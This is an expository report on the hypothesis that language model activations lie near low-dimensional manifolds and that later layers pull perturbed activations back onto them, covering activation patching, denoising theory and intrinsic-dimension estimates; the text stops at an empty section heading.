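# Do language model activations lie near low-dimensional manifolds, and are perturbations mapped back onto them?

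## What is being claimed about language model activations

A language model predicts the next word of a text by passing long lists of numbers, called activations, through a stack of layers. Each list is a point in a space with hundreds or thousands of dimensions. One conjecture is that the activations produced by ordinary text lie close to a curved, low-dimensional surface in this space, called a manifold, and that later layers move a displaced activation back toward it. This would explain why models still produce sensible text when researchers add noise to their activations. It also matters for steering, which means changing a model's behaviour by altering its activations as it runs.

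### Activations and how to replace them

Most current language models are transformers. A transformer first splits the text into tokens (words or pieces of words), looks up a vector for each one, called an embedding, and passes these vectors through a stack of blocks. The Transformer Circuits Thread, an online series of interpretability papers, describes each block as an attention layer followed by an MLP (multilayer perceptron). The attention layer brings in information from other token positions, while the MLP works on each position separately. Both take their input from a running sum, called the residual stream, and add their output to it. After the last block, an unembedding step converts the sum into a score, or logit, for every token in the vocabulary, and a final function turns these scores into probabilities for the next token.

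"Activation" here means the residual stream vector at one token position after one layer. This vector has 768 entries in GPT-2 small, an old model that researchers still use because it takes little compute to run, and 4,096 in Llama 3.1 8B, which *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (2026) uses. A natural activation is one the model produces when it runs on ordinary text. Experimenters can also build synthetic activations, for example by drawing random vectors with the same mean and covariance as a sample of natural ones.

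The standard way to explore this space is activation patching. The experimenter runs the model on a prompt and records the activation at a chosen layer and position. The experimenter then runs the same prompt again, replaces that activation with a different vector, and lets the remaining layers compute as usual. Janiak, Karwowski and colleagues (2024), in *Characterizing stable regions in the residual stream of LLMs*, write the patched run as a function of the inserted vector, with the prompt fixed, so that everything above the patch becomes a map whose input the experimenter controls. Heimersheim and Mendel (2024), in *Activation plateaus & sensitive directions in GPT2*, replaced the last token's activation at the input to the second block of GPT-2 small and measured the effect near the end of the model. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026), in *Evidence for feature-specific error correction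 in LLMs*, used much the same method on six models with 1.7 to 9 billion parameters.

These experiments often measure the effect in two ways. The L2 distance is the straight-line distance between the late-layer activations of the patched and unpatched runs. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence compares the two runs' probabilities for the next token. If the unpatched run gives token t the probability P(t) and the patched run gives it Q(t), the divergence is the sum over all tokens of P(t) · log(P(t)/Q(t)), which is zero only when the two sets of probabilities agree. For example, if the unpatched model gives two words a 50 per cent chance each, a shift to 60 and 40 per cent yields a divergence of 0.02, and a shift to 90 and 10 per cent yields 0.51. Heimersheim and Mendel used 0.5 as their threshold for deciding that a perturbation had affected the prediction. Only the L2 distance can detect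 an internal change that doesn't affect the prediction.

There is also a choice about how to perturb. Simply adding a vector changes the activation's length as well as its direction, and a model may react to either. Many experiments therefore rotate the activation and keep its length constant:

a(α) = cos α · a + sin α · ‖a‖ · u

Here a is the original activation, ‖a‖ is its length, u is a unit vector perpendicular to a, and α is the angle of rotation. The size of a norm-matched perturbation is measured by α. At 90 degrees, the perturbed activation has no component in the original direction.

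### Manifolds, dimension and displacement

A manifold is a set that looks like flat space near each of its points. The surface of a globe is a two-dimensional manifold in three-dimensional space, because two numbers, latitude and longitude, are enough to specify a place on it. A manifold's intrinsic dimension is the number of coordinates needed to specify a point locally. Its linear dimension is the dimension of the smallest flat space that contains the whole set. A circle has an intrinsic dimension of one, since a single angle picks out any point on it, but a linear dimension of two, since it fits in a plane but not in a line. A curve that keeps bending in new directions can have a linear dimension in the hundreds and still have an intrinsic dimension of one.

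In *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior* (2026), researchers gave Llama 3.1 8B tasks whose answers run in a cycle and averaged the layer-28 activations for each answer. The averages formed a nearly circular loop in the two directions along which the activations varied most, so one angle was enough to describe a position on the loop.

Real data never lie exactly on a clean geometric shape, so the notes on *Manifold Learning* (2014) describe data as concentrated on or near a structure with fewer dimensions than the surrounding space. Classical methods such as factor analysis can find this structure if it is flat. This report is concerned with curved structures, which are harder to find.

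A circle drawn on a sheet of paper shows how a point can leave such a set. At the top of the circle, the tangent line runs left to right. A very small push left or right keeps a point there approximately on the circle, and is called a tangential displacement. A push toward the top edge of the sheet, toward the circle's centre, or off the paper moves the point off the circle, and is called a normal displacement. The point has one tangential direction and two independent normal directions. Goodfellow, Bengio and Courville (2016), in *Deep Learning*, give the general rule that on a d-dimensional manifold, d basis vectors span the local directions in which a point can move while staying on the manifold.

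The distinction holds only for small steps. If the dot moves along the tangent line by a tenth of the circle's radius, it ends up about 0.5% of the radius away from the circle, and this gap grows roughly with the square of the step. A long push in a straight line therefore leaves a curved manifold, even if the push starts in a direction along the manifold.

If activations with 4,096 entries lay on a 20-dimensional manifold, each point would have 20 independent tangential directions and 4,076 normal ones. A push in a uniformly random direction would have on average only 20/4,096 of its squared length, about half a per cent, in the tangential directions, so such noise would be almost entirely normal displacement. Heimersheim and Mendel by default used noise that copies the covariance of natural activations, for which the tangential share can be larger.

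### The puzzle and the conjecture

Small random changes to a natural activation hardly alter the model's output. When Heimersheim and Mendel rotated GPT-2 small's activations in random directions, the predicted probabilities barely moved until about 40 degrees. When they started from a synthetic activation, the output began to change immediately. Researchers call this region of little change around a natural activation an activation plateau. A transformer's design gives no obvious reason to expect plateaus, because the layers after the change receive only the altered vector at that position, with no copy of the original to compare it with, and those layers must still respond when an activation differs because the text differs.

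Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim raised the manifold explanation in June 2026, in a short discussion of alternative interpretations of their results. Their experiments had supported a different account, in which the model protects particular directions in activation space. But they granted that plateaus might reflect learned robustness unrelated to error correction, or that a model might correct errors without relying on fixed directions. In the second case, natural activations may lie on a lower-dimensional manifold, and the plateaus could come from a mechanism by which "small off-manifold perturbations are mapped back on-manifold". They cite a textbook and a 2023 study of language models for the manifold, but they cite no source for the mapping back and did not test it. They say only that it would be broadly consistent with their results.

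The suggestion contains three claims:

1. Natural activations at a given layer lie on or near a set of low intrinsic dimension.
2. Later layers shrink normal displacements, so that an activation pushed off this set ends up nearer to it.
3. The layers do this without giving special treatment to feature directions, that is, directions that each stand for one concept.

*Why Steering Works* (2026) formalizes the low-dimensionality claim. It assumes that each layer has a low-dimensional set and that, for inputs the model handles stably, the activation lies on or near this set with high probability. The assumption does not specify the set's shape or quantify "low" and "near". A set with 20 dimensions out of 4,096 would be a much more striking discovery than one with a thousand. The assumption also does not cover what the network does with points away from the set. For example, a layer that doubled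 every vector would keep natural activations on a low-dimensional set, but a perturbed activation would stay just as far from the set relative to the size of the activations.

A perturbed activation is "mapped back" if later layers bring it close to the natural activations at those layers. Each layer has its own set of natural activations, so a point displaced at layer 2 can be near layer 20's set by layer 20, but it cannot return to layer 2's. It may also differ from the activation that the unperturbed run would have produced, because the part of the perturbation tangent to the manifold may survive. Distances must be measured relative to the size of the activations, which generally grow from layer to layer. The conjecture requires layers to contract, meaning shrink these relative distances between nearby points, in the directions normal to the manifold without shrinking them as much in the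 tangential directions. A layer that contracted all directions equally would also merge activations that represent different texts.

Such shrinking does not require a low-dimensional manifold. In *Language Model Activations Inhabit Privileged Error-Correcting Basins*, Finlayson, Pernice and colleagues (2026) propose that layers move disturbed activations into attracting basins. These are regions that the layers compress relative to their surroundings, and displaced points move toward their interior. A basin can have as many dimensions as the space around it. Finlayson and colleagues suggest only that very similar activations, such as those for one token in slightly different contexts, may lie on a low-dimensional manifold, and they leave that question to later work. Their proposal is thus close to the second claim, but they take no firm position on the first.

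### The rival explanation

The third claim contrasts the conjecture with the explanation that Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim favour. Many researchers hold that a model represents each concept, such as French or the past tense, by a direction in activation space, and that an activation is roughly the sum of the directions of the concepts present. A model seems to need far more concepts than it has dimensions, but it could represent them by superposition, using directions that are only nearly at right angles to one another. Each active concept, or feature, then produces a small false signal along the directions of many others, which is called interference. A network that computes with such features has to suppress the false signals and keep the true ones, so it should respond more readily to a push along a feature direction than along a generic one. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim call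 this feature-specific error correction, and their measurements on candidate feature directions fit it. On this account, a plateau exists because random noise spreads thinly over thousands of features and leaves each of them below the level at which the network reacts.

The two explanations overlap. Heimersheim and Mendel guess that an activation in GPT-2 small contains on the order of a hundred active features out of some 20,000. If so, activations with the same active features differ in about a hundred directions out of 768, and they lie near a set of fairly low intrinsic dimension. So evidence for low dimension doesn't count against feature-specific correction. The explanations make different predictions about a push along the direction of a feature that is absent from the text. If the network protects feature directions, it should correct such a push less than a generic one of the same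 size. If it only restores points to the manifold, the correction should depend on whether the push runs along the manifold at that place or away from it.

### Why an unchanged output does not show a return

Even a perfectly flat plateau would leave the second claim open. Blocks add to the residual stream without overwriting it, so a displacement remains unless later blocks add something that cancels it. If a random displacement lay in directions that no later layer takes as input, it would reach the final layer intact without changing the prediction, and the activation would still be as far from its natural place as at the start. Alternatively, the activation might move along the manifold to a neighbouring point that leads to the same next word. The displacement could also stay constant while the rest of the stream grows, which would count as contraction relative to the stream's length even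 though no layer had corrected anything.

In the comments under *Activation plateaus & sensitive directions in GPT2*, Lawrence Chan, who co-authored the theory of computation in superposition that had prompted the experiments, argued that a model that behaves correctly on ordinary text must give similar outputs for similar inputs. One should therefore expect plateaus around natural activations whether or not superposition exists. Heimersheim agreed, but replied that this does not explain how the model manages to be insensitive. He did have evidence against the idea that the final conversion into probabilities hides the change. The difference between natural and random activations disappeared when he perturbed the twelfth layer instead of the second, and the L2 distances in late layers had also shown plateaus. The layers in between evidently contribute to the insensitivity, but a small distance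 at the last layer does not establish that a perturbed activation has moved toward the natural ones. Testing that requires comparing the perturbed activation with natural activations at each layer.

The layers may not remove every trace of a perturbation. *Language models recognize dropout and Gaussian noise applied to their activations* (2026) describes an experiment in which models saw two copies of a sentence, with the activations of only one perturbed. Above a certain level of noise, the models could identify the perturbed copy. After ruling out two simple explanations based on the probability the model assigned to the sentences, the paper speculates that models may track how far "off-manifold" a sentence is. If so, natural activations do lie near a manifold, but at those noise levels the layers do not fully map perturbed activations back to it.

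## The manifold hypothesis and how a network could pull points back

The idea that data fill only a small, curved part of a large space is older than today's language models. Researchers first applied it to raw inputs such as photographs. Later work on removing noise from data showed how a network could return a displaced point to that part of the space.

### From face images to a general hypothesis

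Tenenbaum, de Silva and Langford (2000), in *A Global Geometric Framework for Nonlinear Dimensionality Reduction*, studied 698 images of a face. Each image had 64 by 64 pixels, so it was a point in a 4,096-dimensional space, but only three things varied between the images: the left–right pose, the up–down pose and the direction of the light. The images therefore lay on a three-dimensional manifold. Principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the straight directions along which data vary most, overestimated the dimension because the manifold bends. Their method, Isomap, connects each image to its nearest neighbours and measures the distance between two distant images along the shortest chain of connections. It then places the images in a low-dimensional space so that straight-line distances match the chain distances as closely as possible. The three coordinates it recovered correlated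 with the two poses and the lighting at 0.99, 0.90 and 0.92.

Roweis and Saul (2000), in *Nonlinear Dimensionality Reduction by Locally Linear Embedding*, gave a general reason to expect such sets. Structure in the world makes inputs correlate, as neighbouring pixels do, so observations should fall on or close to a smooth manifold of few dimensions. They also tried their method on 5,000 words, representing each by how often it appeared in each of 31,000 encyclopedia articles, and words with similar contexts ended up near one another. This is weak evidence that the words lie on a manifold, because the method assumes one and returns a low-dimensional arrangement for any data.

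By 2012 the idea was called the manifold hypothesis and had a wider scope. In *Representation Learning*, Bengio, Courville and Vincent (2012) apply it to real-world data in general. They think it suits images, sounds and text especially well, because an input drawn uniformly at random almost never resembles a natural one. A random string of letters, for example, is hardly ever a sentence. But this argument shows only that natural inputs are rare, and a rare set can still have full dimension. Halving the radius of a ball in 4,096 dimensions divides its volume by 2^4096, but the smaller ball is still 4,096-dimensional.

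### What a test has to fix

Any finite set of points lies on some smooth curve if the curve can be long enough and bend sharply enough. Data can therefore count against the hypothesis only if it limits the manifold's size and bending. In *Testing the Manifold Hypothesis*, Fefferman, Mitter and Narayanan (2013) consider only manifolds with a given dimension d, a volume of at most V and a reach of at least τ. The reach is the largest distance within which every point has a single nearest point on the manifold. A circle's reach is its radius, because its centre is equally far from every point on it. The reach also limits the conjecture that language models map perturbed activations back to the nearest point on a manifold, because that point is guaranteed to be unique only for displacements smaller than the reach.

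Given enough samples, the algorithm returns one of two answers. Either some manifold with roughly these limits lies within a mean squared distance of about ε from the data, or no manifold with somewhat stricter limits lies within a somewhat smaller distance. In borderline cases both answers can be true. The number of samples that guarantees a correct answer doesn't depend on the dimension of the surrounding space, but it grows exponentially with d. For data scaled to fit in a ball of radius 1, with d = 20, V = 1, τ = 0.1 and ε = 0.01, the formula gives about 10^34 samples, ignoring constants and logarithms. Far fewer may be enough, but nobody could run the test on activations with this guarantee.

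Noise makes the task harder still. *The Data Manifold under the Microscope* (2026) works through a later theorem by Fefferman and others on fitting a manifold to noisy data. If the noise has standard deviation σ in each of D coordinates, the theorem's bound on the error is at least on the order of σ√D. Even a standard deviation of 0.1 per coordinate amounts to a distance of 6.4 in 4,096 dimensions.

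Mabrok (2026), in *Latent Semantic Manifolds in Large Language Models*, proposes that at each layer a single smooth, connected manifold contains every activation that any input can produce, and that its dimension is far smaller than the number of coordinates in each activation vector. The hypothesis doesn't limit the manifold's volume or reach. Because a model with a maximum context length has only finitely many possible inputs, a tangled one-dimensional curve could pass through all its activations and satisfy the hypothesis. The hypothesis is therefore informative only when measurements show a low dimension at a stated scale.

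### Weaker versions

The early papers allowed for data that lie on more than one manifold or whose dimension varies from place to place. Tenenbaum and colleagues did not expect a constant dimension when they applied Isomap to 1,000 handwritten 2s, and they found thin tendrils projecting from the main mass of points where writers had exaggerated an extra stroke. Roweis and Saul explained how to treat data on several separate manifolds of different dimensions. *Representation Learning* also allows for this, and requires only that the density of the data fall off sharply away from the manifold.

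Another relaxation lets the set cross itself. *Testing the variety hypothesis* (2025) studies whether data lie near an algebraic variety (the set of solutions to some polynomial equations) of limited dimension and degree. A figure of eight can be a variety but isn't a manifold, because two branches cross at its centre. More generally, a stratified set consists of manifolds of different dimensions joined together, like a sheet of paper with a thread glued to it.

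There is direct evidence against the strict version of the manifold hypothesis for language models, at least at the input. *Revisiting Anisotropy in Language Transformers* (Bernas, Jourdan and colleagues, 2026) cites statistical tests by Robinson and colleagues in which token embeddings often failed to fit a single smooth manifold. Bernas, Jourdan and colleagues therefore assume only that vectors within a small neighbourhood of related meanings concentrate near one or a few low-dimensional manifolds. Mabrok accepts the same finding but expects the later layers to organize activations into a manifold.

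Mapping back would mean different things under different versions of the hypothesis. Where the thread meets the sheet, a push off the thread may move the activation along the sheet, so the same direction can be normal at one activation and tangential at another. An experimenter would therefore have to estimate the tangential directions separately around each activation. If the set consists of separate pieces, a long push may leave the activation closer to a different piece, and moving it to the nearest natural point would then change what it represents.

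### How removing noise moves a point back

The proposed mechanism comes from autoencoders. *Autoencoders*, a chapter of Goodfellow, Bengio and Courville's textbook, defines an autoencoder as a network that learns to copy its input to its output. Designers usually restrict it so it can copy only inputs that resemble its training data. A denoising autoencoder receives a corrupted input and is trained to produce the original.

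Suppose that clean data have density p, and that the corruption adds random Gaussian noise ε with variance σ² in every coordinate. If the training penalizes squared error, the best output for a noisy point x is the average of all the clean points that could have produced it, weighted by their probability:

r(x) = E[p(x − ε) · (x − ε)] / E[p(x − ε)]

Here E stands for the average over the noise. Taking x out of the fraction gives:

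r(x) = x − E[ε · p(x − ε)] / E[p(x − ε)]

When the noise is small, p(x − ε) is approximately p(x) − ε · ∇p(x), where ∇p is the gradient of the density. The noise averages to zero and its square averages to σ² in each coordinate, so the top of the fraction is about −σ²∇p(x) and the bottom is about p(x). Since ∇p divided by p is the gradient of log p, the result is:

r(x) ≈ x + σ² ∇log p(x)

The gradient of log p, called the score, points in the direction of the fastest increase in density. Near a manifold where the data concentrate, it points toward the manifold. According to *Generalized Denoising Auto-Encoders as Generative Models* (2013), Vincent established the connection between denoising and the score in 2011 for certain denoising autoencoders. Alain and Bengio then proved the formula without assuming a particular network design in *What Regularized Auto-Encoders Learn from the Data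 Generating Distribution* (2012). Their theorem describes the best possible denoiser, which a real network with limited capacity and data only approximates.

The approximation fails for data that lie exactly on a manifold, because the density is zero everywhere else and its logarithm has no gradient there. Replacing p with the density of the noisy data fixes this and makes the formula exact for Gaussian noise of any size. Curvature also causes errors, because the denoiser averages over clean points, and the average of points on an arc lies slightly inside the circle. At the circle's centre, the average is the centre itself, so the denoiser doesn't move the point. *Representation Learning* adds that the score can also be zero at a minimum of the density, between two peaks. A denoiser can therefore leave a point in place even if it isn't a natural one.

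A contractive autoencoder can learn something similar without any noise. It trains on clean data, with a penalty on the squared derivatives of its internal code with respect to the input. The penalty applies equally in all directions, but the network must stay sensitive along the manifold to tell neighbouring examples apart, so it loses sensitivity mainly in the normal directions. Alain and Bengio show that denoising with small noise is nearly equivalent to penalizing the squared derivatives of the whole reconstruction, with weight σ². But a contractive autoencoder never receives displaced inputs during training, so training controls its behaviour only very close to the data. *Representation Learning* reports that Rifai and colleagues found relatively few directions of high sensitivity in trained contractive autoencoders, and that these directions differed from input to input. For text documents,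 they seemed to correspond to replacing words with others on the same theme.

### A flat example in 4,096 dimensions

A flat example with illustrative numbers shows how strong the effect can be. Suppose natural activations have 4,096 entries but lie in a 20-dimensional subspace, with variance 1 along each direction in it, and the noise has variance 0.25 in each of the 4,096 dimensions. The best denoiser removes the component outside the subspace, which is all noise, and multiplies the rest by 1/(1 + 0.25) = 0.8.

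A displacement of length 10 from a natural activation in a random direction is again almost entirely normal. Its tangential part has a length of about √(100 · 20/4,096) = 0.70, and its normal part has a length of about 9.98. The denoiser removes the normal part and shrinks the tangential part to 0.56, so the outputs for the original and displaced activations differ by 0.56, while the inputs differed by 10.

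The denoiser fits the conjecture even better when displacements are measured relative to the activation's length. A natural activation in this example has a typical length of √20, or about 4.5, and the denoiser shrinks both it and the tangential displacement by a factor of 0.8. The displacement therefore stays at about 16% of the activation's length. In relative terms, the denoiser erases normal displacements and preserves tangential ones exactly.

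This calculation doesn't use feature directions. Rotating the axes within the subspace, or labeling some of its directions as concepts, would not change any of the numbers. But a push of length 10 that lies wholly inside the subspace would leave a difference of 8, about 14 times as much as a random push. If feature directions run along the manifold, a model that only denoises will therefore respond more strongly to them than to random directions. An experiment that compares pushes along feature directions with random pushes can be evidence against the manifold account only if both have equally large components along the manifold.

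If natural activations lie only near the subspace, the best denoiser moves displaced points only part of the way back to it. With a natural variance of 0.01 in each normal direction and a noise variance of 0.25, it keeps 0.01/(0.01 + 0.25), or about 4%, of a normal displacement. If the two variances were equal, it would keep half.

This is difficult to carry over to a transformer. An autoencoder builds its output from scratch, so any part of the input it doesn't use disappears, but a displacement in the residual stream remains until a block cancels it. To act as this denoiser, a block would have to write r(x) − x, which subtracts all of the displacement's normal part and a fifth of its tangential part, so the block's output must depend on the displacement.

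### Point attractors and continuous attractors

When a denoising step is repeated, the state may eventually settle. The classic example is the Hopfield network, a 1982 model of memory that stores a list of patterns and updates its units until they stop changing. Ideally, each stored pattern is a point attractor, meaning that every state that starts close enough to it ends there. A continuous attractor is a curve or surface of resting states. A state displaced from it returns to it, but can come to rest anywhere on it. Neuroscientists have used ring-shaped continuous attractors to model an animal's sense of direction, where each position on the ring represents a heading.

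Autoencoders can behave either way. Alain and Bengio illustrate strong regularization with a one-dimensional example with three training points. The reconstruction is nearly flat around each training point, so nearby inputs move toward that point. *Autoencoders* describes a similar set of isolated points as a collection of zero-dimensional manifolds. When the data vary continuously, the reconstruction has to preserve position along the manifold, so it behaves more like a continuous attractor.

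Even so, the flat denoiser isn't quite a continuous attractor. Applying it ten times would shrink distances along the manifold to 0.8^10, or about 11%, of their original size, and applying it many more times would bring every activation to the centre of the distribution, where the density is highest. The best denoiser generally pulls points somewhat along the manifold toward denser parts. Only a step that restored the activations' length could keep this pull from merging the activations.

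A language model has a fixed number of blocks with different weights, so its activations never literally settle into an attractor, but point and continuous attractors still suggest different predictions. If the layers act like point attractors, two natural activations in the same region should converge, and the model loses the difference between their texts. If the layers act like a continuous attractor, the two activations should keep their relative distance while displacements perpendicular to the manifold shrink. The manifold conjecture requires the second pattern. The basins that Finlayson and colleagues propose are compatible with either, because the layers can compress a region without reducing it to a point.

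### Why low dimension does not give robustness

The denoiser is robust because it was trained on displaced points. A network trained only on points on the manifold need not be robust to displacements off it. Melamed, Yehudai and Vardi (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Exist in Two-Layer ReLU Networks for Low Dimensional Linear Subspaces*, prove this for a simple classifier with one hidden layer of ReLU neurons, which output zero for negative inputs. The training data lie in a flat subspace, and training adjusts only the hidden layer's weights. Each update to a neuron's weights is a combination of training inputs, so it also lies in the subspace. The components of the weights perpendicular to the subspace therefore keep their random initial values, and the classifier still responds to displacements in those directions.

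They also give a lower bound on the size of this reaction. Let d be the number of input dimensions, ℓ the number of dimensions outside the subspace, and k/m the share of hidden neurons that are active for a given input. With high probability, the output's gradient in the normal directions has a length of at least √(kℓ/(2md)). For a 20-dimensional subspace of a 4,096-dimensional space, with half the neurons active, this is about 0.5. The flat example had the same geometry, but its denoiser's gradient in the normal directions was zero. The bound grows as the data's dimension falls, so in this setting a lower dimension makes the network less robust.

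A separate theorem shows that a small normal push can flip the classifier's answer, but only if ℓ is much larger than the number of neurons. With the numbers above, the theorem covers networks of at most ten neurons. The bound on the gradient has no such restriction. For realistic networks, the evidence that small normal pushes flip the answer is experimental. Melamed and colleagues report that Shamir and colleagues (2021) found that the decision boundaries of trained classifiers lie close to the data manifold, so very small normal pushes changed the prediction. They also cite Stutz and colleagues (2019), who studied normal perturbations in non-linear models empirically.

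These results concern adversarial pushes, which are chosen for their effect. Random pushes of the same length usually change the output much less. If the normal gradient has a length of 0.5 and we treat the network as linear, a push of length 10 straight along the gradient changes the output by about 5. A random push of that length is spread over 4,076 normal directions and typically changes the output by about 0.08. A network can therefore look robust to random noise without returning anything to the manifold, and still be vulnerable to adversarial pushes. This spreading can't fully explain activation plateaus, though, because it should make the network equally robust around synthetic activations, and in GPT-2 small those lacked the plateau that natural activations had.

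Novak and colleagues (2018) studied something closer to that contrast. They found that trained image classifiers were less sensitive to perturbations near their training data than away from it. Ordinary training can thus produce some local robustness without an explicit denoising task. This finding is compatible with the adversarial results, since a network may react weakly to most perturbations and strongly to a few. It does not show whether the network's layers move perturbed points closer to the data.

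### What next-token training could teach

Next-token training never gives a layer a noisy activation with the clean version as its target. A model will learn to remove noise only if doing so improves its predictions, so noise has to be present during training.

Dropout is the most direct source of noise in models trained with it. During training, it sets a random share of a vector's entries to zero and scales up the rest. Dropping a tenth of the entries adds noise about a third as long as the vector itself, and later layers must still predict the next token. This resembles a denoising task, but dropout adds more noise to coordinates with larger entries, while the derivation assumes equal noise in every coordinate. Comparing plateaus in two models that differ only in whether they were trained with dropout could measure its contribution.

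Earlier layers also produce noise, such as interference between features in superposition. But on ordinary text this noise is already part of the natural activations. A model that learns to tolerate it learns to handle variation within the natural set, or within its thickness. This does not guarantee that the model can handle displacements far larger than any that occur naturally.

Each training update to the early layers also disturbs the inputs of the later ones. Bernas and colleagues tracked token embeddings across training checkpoints. In the Pythia and SmolLM2 models, frequent tokens stayed closer to their average positions than rare ones, with a correlation of about −0.5 between log frequency and mean distance. If this movement makes later layers more robust, plateaus should be wider around rare tokens. But the movement may be too slow to have this effect, since later layers can adapt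 to it as it happens.

The remaining candidate is a preference for smooth functions, which doesn't require noise. Melamed and colleagues found that smaller initial weights or L2 regularization, which penalizes large weights, made their classifier more robust to pushes perpendicular to the data manifold. The penalty helps because, if the data never vary in some direction, the training loss doesn't counteract it there, and the weights in that direction shrink toward zero. Language model developers commonly apply a similar penalty, called weight decay.

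Bernas and colleagues argue that gradient descent has a related bias in transformers. They reason that a short step along a smooth manifold barely leaves the tangent plane, so the normal parts of the activations are much smaller than the tangential parts and produce much smaller weight updates. In ten language models, they compared gradients along the main directions of variation in the activations with gradients along other directions. In a middle layer of OLMo-1B, the squared gradient per dimension was about 59 times as large along the main directions early in training and 22 times as large late in training. Some gap is expected, because they chose the main directions by how much the activations varied. A weight gradient is a sum of products of activations and error signals, so it tends to be larger where activations vary more.

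The bias also has an ambiguous effect on robustness. If normal directions receive almost no updates, their weights stay near their initial values, which is what made the simple classifier vulnerable. Bernas and colleagues reply that these initial weights are weak compared with the trained tangential ones, so attention becomes relatively insensitive to normal displacements. They add that the residual connection only copies the normal part forward. On this account, a displacement matters less as the tangential signal grows, but it remains in the stream. Weight decay would not remove it either, because a block whose weights do not respond to normal directions cannot cancel a displacement along them. Of the candidates here, only noise during training would train a block to cancel displacements, and only if the noise would otherwise have made the prediction worse.

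## Measured dimension of language model activations

Researchers have tested the conjecture's first claim, that natural activations lie on or near a set of low intrinsic dimension, more than its other two. They typically run several thousand texts through a model, keep one activation per text at each layer, and estimate the dimension of each layer's set of points. Most estimates are between 5 and 100, for activations with hundreds or thousands of entries. The reliability of these estimates depends on how the estimators work and which activations are sampled.

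### Counting directions of variation

The simplest estimates come from PCA and use the variance λ of the data along each of its directions. One can count how many directions, starting with the largest, it takes to reach a fixed share of the total variance, such as 90 per cent. *Evidence from fMRI Supports a Two-Phase Abstraction Process in Language Models* (2024) calls this count the linear effective dimension. The participation ratio needs no threshold:

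PR = (λ₁ + λ₂ + …)² / (λ₁² + λ₂² + …)

If k directions share the variance equally and the rest have none, the participation ratio is k.

These measures can give very different results when a few directions dominate. Suppose one direction has a variance of 100 and 99 others have a variance of 1 each. It takes 81 directions to reach 90 per cent of the total variance, but the participation ratio is only 3.9. *Bridging Information-Theoretic and Geometric Compression in Language Models* (Cheng, Kervadec and Baroni, 2023) counts the directions whose variance exceeds a twentieth of the largest, which would give 1 in this example.

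Both measures also treat the data as flat, so they can far exceed the intrinsic dimension of a curved set. To detect a curved set of low dimension, researchers use estimators that use only each point's near neighbours, because a curved set is nearly flat over short distances.

### Estimating dimension from neighbours

The most common of these is TwoNN, which Facco and colleagues published in 2017. For each point it needs only the distance r₁ to the nearest neighbour and the distance r₂ to the second nearest. Suppose that the points near it are spread evenly over a d-dimensional manifold. The number of points within a radius r then grows in proportion to r^d. Given the second neighbour's distance r₂, the first neighbour is equally likely to be anywhere in the ball of radius r₂. The chance that it lies within r₂/μ of the centre is the volume of the smaller ball divided by that of the larger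 one, which is μ^(−d). The ratio of the two distances therefore follows a Pareto law:

P(r₂/r₁ > μ) = μ^(−d)

The median ratio is 2 in one dimension but only 1.035 in 20 dimensions. Nearly all of a 20-dimensional ball's volume lies close to its surface, so both neighbours tend to be almost equally far away.

Under this law, the logarithm of the ratio has an average of 1/d. The maximum-likelihood estimate of d is the number of points N divided by the sum of the logarithms:

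d = N / (log μ₁ + log μ₂ + … + log μ_N)

For example, suppose five points have ratios of 1.05, 1.10, 1.02, 1.08 and 1.04. The natural logarithms of these ratios are 0.0488, 0.0953, 0.0198, 0.0770 and 0.0392. Dividing five by their sum, 0.2801, gives an estimate of about 17.9. The standard error is around 45 per cent of the estimate with five points, but around 1 per cent with 10,000. Random error is therefore a minor problem in the studies below, and the main risk is that the points are not evenly spread, as the method assumes. Researchers often discard the largest tenth of the ratios and fit a line to the distribution of the rest, because the largest ratios fit the law least well.

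Levina and Bickel's older estimator, from 2004, uses k neighbours of each point x. If T_j is the distance to the j-th neighbour, the local estimate is:

d(x) = (k − 1) / [log(T_k/T₁) + … + log(T_k/T_(k−1))]

Levina and Bickel average these local estimates over all points. MacKay and Ghahramani later proposed averaging the inverses and inverting the result, which is identical to TwoNN when k = 2. The choice matters most when k is small. On the five ratios above, the plain average gives 24.0 instead of 17.9, because the ratio of 1.02 contributes a local estimate of 50.

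A newer method, GRIDE (generalized ratios intrinsic dimension estimator), compares each point's distances to its k-th and 2k-th nearest neighbours. Raising k widens the neighbourhood, so researchers can check whether the estimate changes with scale.

### Measurements before 2025

Early work on transformers mostly studied data other than text. Valeriani, Doimo and colleagues (2023), in *The geometry of hidden representations of large transformer models*, applied TwoNN to models of proteins and images. In three protein models whose activations had 480 to 2,560 entries, the estimated dimension rose to between 20 and 32 in the first third of the layers, then fell to between 5 and 7. They averaged the activations over all positions in each protein, and found in a separate image model that averaging lowers the estimate. Their analysis of text was only preliminary. On a set of film-review sentences,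 the estimated dimension of Llama 2 70B's activations rose and fell three times across the layers.

Cheng, Kervadec and Baroni wrote the language model study that Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim cite as evidence for the manifold. They ran three OPT models, with 1,024, 2,048 and 4,096 entries per activation, on more than 20 datasets and used the last token of each sequence. Their main estimator, expected simplex skewness, takes ten neighbours of a point and measures how close to perpendicular the lines from their centre to each neighbour are. Random directions are closer to perpendicular in higher dimensions. They kept the highest estimate from any layer, which was below 100 for all but a few datasets. This estimate stayed roughly the same as the number of entries quadrupled, as one would expect if the dimension came from the text and not from the width of the model.

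There is evidence that the measured dimension reflects a property of the text. In the largest OPT model, datasets that the model predicted less well had higher dimensions, with a rank correlation of 0.51. But the value depends on the estimator. Cheng, Kervadec and Baroni tried 12 estimators and discarded three. One of these gave a dimension of 10 for almost every layer of every dataset, and the other two gave roughly the number of entries in the activation vector. They attributed these results to difficulty in tuning the estimators, and did not claim that any of the remaining nine gave the true dimension.

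Cheng, Doimo and colleagues (2024), in *Emergence of a High-Dimensional Abstraction Phase in Language Transformers*, measured the dimension of activations across the layers of five models with about 7 billion parameters, including Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B. They recorded the residual stream at the last token of 20-token sequences and estimated its dimension with GRIDE. The dimension was on the order of 10, although each activation vector has 4,096 entries, and in four of the models it peaked somewhere between layers 7 and 20. An untrained model had no such peak. Repeating part of the experiment with 128-token sequences gave very similar results.

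Cheng, Kervadec and Baroni found that removing the text's structure by shuffling the words within each sequence raised the dimension, but Cheng, Doimo and colleagues found that shuffling a whole corpus lowered it in the middle layers. They shuffled differently, used different estimators, and compared different layers, so both results may be correct. Together, the results show that even the direction of an effect on the estimated dimension can depend on the method.

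### Recent measurements

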